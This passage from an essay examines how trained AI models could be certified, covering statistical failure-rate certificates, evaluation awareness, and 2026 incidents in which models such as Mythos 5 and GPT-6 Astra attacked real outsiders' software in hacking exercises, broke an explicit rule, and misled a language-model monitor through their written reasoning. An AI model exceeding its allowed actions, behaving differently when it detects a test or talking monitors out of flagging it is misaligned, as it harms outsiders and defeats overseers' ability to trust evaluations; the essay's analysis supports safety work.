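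Approving a trained model on test results alone would be close to how aviation treats simple electronics, where exhaustive tests can replace most of the design paperwork. That approach depends on having a finite list of inputs and a correct answer for each. EASA and the FAA have issued initial guidance on machine learning. EASA expects evidence for a model's whole operational design domain, the conditions it is meant to work in, and statistical tests alone can't supply that evidence.

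### A certificate based on statistics

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose certifying models without access to their internals. They point out that the EU's AI Act and similar frameworks require risk to be acceptable but set no numerical limit. Under their proposal, a public authority would first set the highest acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of disturbances the model must withstand, ε. For an automatic braking system, ε might cover glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise.

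Testers would then take a photograph that the network classifies correctly, for example as showing a pedestrian, and make many slightly altered copies. For each copy, they record the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong answer. If these values follow a bell curve, either directly or after a mathematical transformation, the testers use the curve to calculate how often confidence in a wrong answer would exceed a set threshold. They repeat this for randomly chosen photographs, average the results and add a margin for sampling error. The model passes if the total is no higher than δ.

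Researchers have checked the method on networks of 300 neurons, which are small enough for an exact calculation. The estimates were within 1% of the true values and took less than 16 minutes, compared with hours for the exact method.

Levy and Perl's braking example uses aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours, which is far too ambitious. Their margin comes from a formula called Hoeffding's inequality. For a margin of t at 99% confidence, the number of photographs needed is

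n = ln(100) ÷ (2t²).

If t is one in a billion, n is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. A computer processing a million photographs a second would need about 73,000 years to get through that many. The bell curve is also a problem, because a one-in-a-billion event lies six standard deviations from the average, and 1,000 samples rarely include a value more than four away. Testers would be relying on the curve where they have no data. The proposal also includes none of the design analysis that supports the limit in aviation.

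Looser margins need far fewer photographs. A margin of one in 100 needs about 23,000, and one in 1,000 needs 2.3 million. Such margins could suit a narrow tool whose errors somebody can catch. The best argument for the proposal is that an authority would have to state publicly how many failures it accepts, and anyone could repeat the test after an update. Current rules mostly require documents about the development process, which a developer can produce without making any claim that a test could refute.

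The proposal suits language models less well. When testers add typing errors to text, the confidence values often don't follow a bell curve, so the formal guarantee no longer holds. In one comparison, though, the estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the truth. Levy and Perl cite work in which small changes to the format of a harmful request made leading models switch between refusing and complying 5–20% of the time. They acknowledge that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, and that the certificate doesn't cover deliberate attacks or situations outside ε.

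### A billion uses

Suppose testers give a model three million tasks, chosen to match real use, and it never fails. By the 3/n rule, they can be 95% confident that it fails no more than about once in a million tasks. If people then use it a billion times, it could still fail about 1,000 times.

A regulator might accept 1,000 failures if each were a bad translation. It might even accept 1,000 serious injuries from a medicine that saved many more lives, because the patients who bear the risk may also benefit. An AI model that can send messages and run programs can harm people who have never used it, and one failure can affect many of them. For AI that might threaten humanity's survival, Bloomfield and Rushby tentatively suggest a failure rate of 10⁻¹². Demonstrating that rate would take three trillion tests without a failure.

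The limit also stops holding if the tests differ from real use. If 1% of the billion uses are of a kind nobody tested, and the model fails in one in 1,000 of those, that adds 10,000 failures. Testers of a model that reads mammograms can avoid most of this problem by collecting mammograms from the clinics that will use it, but for a general assistant there is no complete list of tasks to draw from, because users keep inventing new ones.

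Open-ended tasks also take longer and are harder to judge. The test runs in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems each lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Three million runs of ten hours would take one copy of a model about 3,400 years. A developer could run thousands of copies at once, but someone would still have to judge whether each run had gone well.

Frequent updates make things worse, because each one usually resets the count of clean tests, and newer versions aren't always safer. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that, in a set of 100 simulated scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, while its successors GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra did so in 7% and 32% of runs. Anyone who judged the later models by GPT-5.5's perfect score would have underestimated how often they attacked outsiders.

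A good result in one role doesn't necessarily apply to another either. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) reported no confirmed case of sabotage of safety research by four models working as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. That was reassuring about those models in that job, but it would have been little help in predicting what a different model did in a hacking exercise three months later.

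### When the model can recognise a test

A tablet cannot recognise a trial. A trained model sometimes can, and it may then behave differently. AI researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

Conventional products can also behave differently during tests if somebody designs them to. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions when the software detected an official test, and researchers uncovered the problem by measuring exhaust on the road. But an engineer with the source code could have found the instructions responsible. A trained model can develop this behavior without anybody intending it, and an engineer could not trace it to a line of code.

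Suppose a model recognises nine in ten tests as tests and makes no errors in those, but otherwise fails once in 1,000 tasks. Testers will see one failure in 10,000 tasks, while users will see one in 1,000. If the model recognises every test, testers will learn nothing about how it behaves in use, even from three million tests without a failure.

Drug trials have a milder version of the problem, since volunteers know they are in a trial and may take better care of themselves. But this is also true of the placebo group, so the effect largely cancels out when investigators compare the groups. A safety test of a model usually measures how often the model fails, without a comparison group, so any change in behavior caused by being tested remains in the result.

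The AISI incident shows how hard such results are to interpret. In July 2026 the institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately left on. The model went beyond the exercise and tried to get malicious code into software maintained by a real person. AISI (2026) said no real-world harm resulted. The model took actions affecting outsiders in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

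Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet connection. They stopped the exercise just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its work so far, indicating that the software's maintainer was a real person and the internet was real. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed, even with all 16. But when the researchers separately asked it about the same situation, it usually acknowledged, after about four additions, that an attack would harm a real person and was not part of the exercise. Questioning the model was therefore a poor substitute for observing what it did.

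Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through the 100 scenarios mentioned above. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, and its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. However, Mythos 5 wrote that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) in only 2% of runs, and the newer Anthropic models wrote this far more often. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the drop is due to better behaviour and how much to better recognition of tests.

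A model can also look worse than it is if it correctly concludes that its surroundings are simulated and attacks because it thinks nobody can be hurt. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated. Its 32% may therefore overstate what it would do to real people, although the attacks still broke its instructions.

In Anthropic's own incidents, the models made the opposite mistake and took real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation as it attacked real systems. When researchers showed the same evidence piece by piece to fresh copies of the model, the copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic calls Mythos 5's error biased reasoning, in which a model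 reads the evidence in whatever way lets it continue its task.

Anthropic at first accepted the model's explanation. Its July report described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models apparently believed their targets were simulated. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on the model's own statements.

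Before Mythos 5 was released, nobody had tested it on an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. Like Boeing's testers of the 787 battery, the auditors missed the danger because they had not thought of it. Once researchers tried the right scenario in simulations, the model misbehaved readily, and in Anthropic's replication it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, and neither set of incidents shows a model passing its safety tests by hiding what it would do. Evaluation awareness is a further problem, and it matters most for the newer models, which score better.

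A regulator would also have no single failure rate to put on a certificate. Mythos 5.1 almost never completed an attack in AISI's scenarios, but it took harmful actions about 30% of the time in Anthropic's replication. The two tests measured somewhat different things. Anthropic suspects its simulation was not realistic enough, and it describes building tests that represent real use as an open research problem.

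### Trusting the model less

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that a thorough understanding of trained models is currently infeasible, and that testing can't replace it where failures must be very rare. They would certify the system around the model and rely on the model as little as possible. In one example, an AI system flies an unmanned aircraft, and conventional software takes over if the aircraft is about to leave a permitted block of airspace. As with the monitor for the ground spoilers, the safety case then depends on the simple software and not on why the AI system steers as it does.

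The guard software has to detect danger without relying on AI. That is easy if it needs only the aircraft's position, but a guard for a driverless car has to detect pedestrians, which may require a trained model in complicated traffic. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the system kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never correctly predicted her path. A simple emergency brake avoids some of these errors, but it reacts late and doesn't prevent every kind of accident.

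Safeguards that use AI can also make the same mistakes as the model they check. Anthropic tested a language-model monitor on the records of its own incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted Mythos 5's written argument that everything was simulated. When researchers removed the written reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. A separate filter, which judges each action before the computer carries it out, would have blocked 66% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident, 55% in another incident and 7% in a third.

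The best objection to Bloomfield and Rushby is that nobody can draw a boundary around a general assistant as they can around an aircraft. The same email can be helpful or fraudulent depending on facts that a simple guard can't check. On this view, developers have to make the model itself trustworthy. They have made some progress. Anthropic found less bias in its newest models' reasoning, and reports that it can reduce this bias further by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for accepting failure.

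Bloomfield and Rushby accept that most systems will need both approaches. For now, their preference for guards has better support, because the evidence of progress comes from simulations that newer models may recognise. Anthropic also believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test computers had been cut off from the internet as intended, so a very crude guard would have been enough.

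### Whether AI developers can copy other engineers

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, has argued that AI developers should adopt the safety practices of other engineering fields. In 2021 he called rejecting those practices "one of the dumbest mistakes" a group of very smart people had ever made. In 2022 he proposed writing hundreds of pages of specifications that would set out the required behaviour and acceptable errors for each area of use.

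Byrnes wrote his essay partly as a reply. Before he turned to AI safety, he worked as a physicist at a firm whose engineers built missile guidance systems and a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. By his account, the engineers knew what a device had to do in every situation that mattered, and what heat, vibration and radiation it would face. They predicted its performance from the properties of its parts, then tested whether the measurements matched their predictions. The sensor worked on its first flight into an environment that nobody could fully reproduce on Earth.

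Byrnes doubts that anyone can write such a specification for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. His example is an AI system that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon. In 1994 nobody could have specified how to run a modern cloud computing business, because nobody had thought of one. But he also believes that developers need the kind of understanding those engineers had. An AI system that could take power irreversibly would have to behave well the first time it had the chance. He doesn't know how to achieve this, and he blames OpenAI and its competitors for racing ahead without it.

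The strongest reply to Byrnes is that a specification only needs to list what the AI system must not do. One commenter recommends the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's methods, which start from unwanted outcomes and identify the system states that could lead to them. Another points out that AI companies already write long specifications for chatbots. Byrnes answers that a capable system will find loopholes in any list of rules, and that a system that reliably followed the spirit of the rules would need only one rule, such as "Don't do bad things."

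Another objection is that developers can learn by trial and error if AI improves gradually. Byrnes replies that the system will eventually face situations unlike any safe test. A car that is 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry track may still fail on a cold, wet road, and engineers need to understand the car to predict whether it will. His argument is strongest for highly autonomous AI and much weaker for an AI that reads mammograms, which can keep doing the job it did in the trial.

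The 2026 incidents support part of each side's case. None of the instructions in Anthropic's tests said which systems the models were allowed to attack, and Achiam's specifications are meant to prevent that kind of omission. A written rule also made attacks much less common in the AISI replay. Information that the target was real had not stopped Mythos 5 in any observed run, but when researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs.

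Byrnes can cite those three runs, in which the model broke an explicit rule. In flight software, engineers could trace such a violation to the code that caused it. Järviniemi and colleagues could only hypothesise that training had favoured finishing the task, and they describe their evidence for this as relatively indirect.
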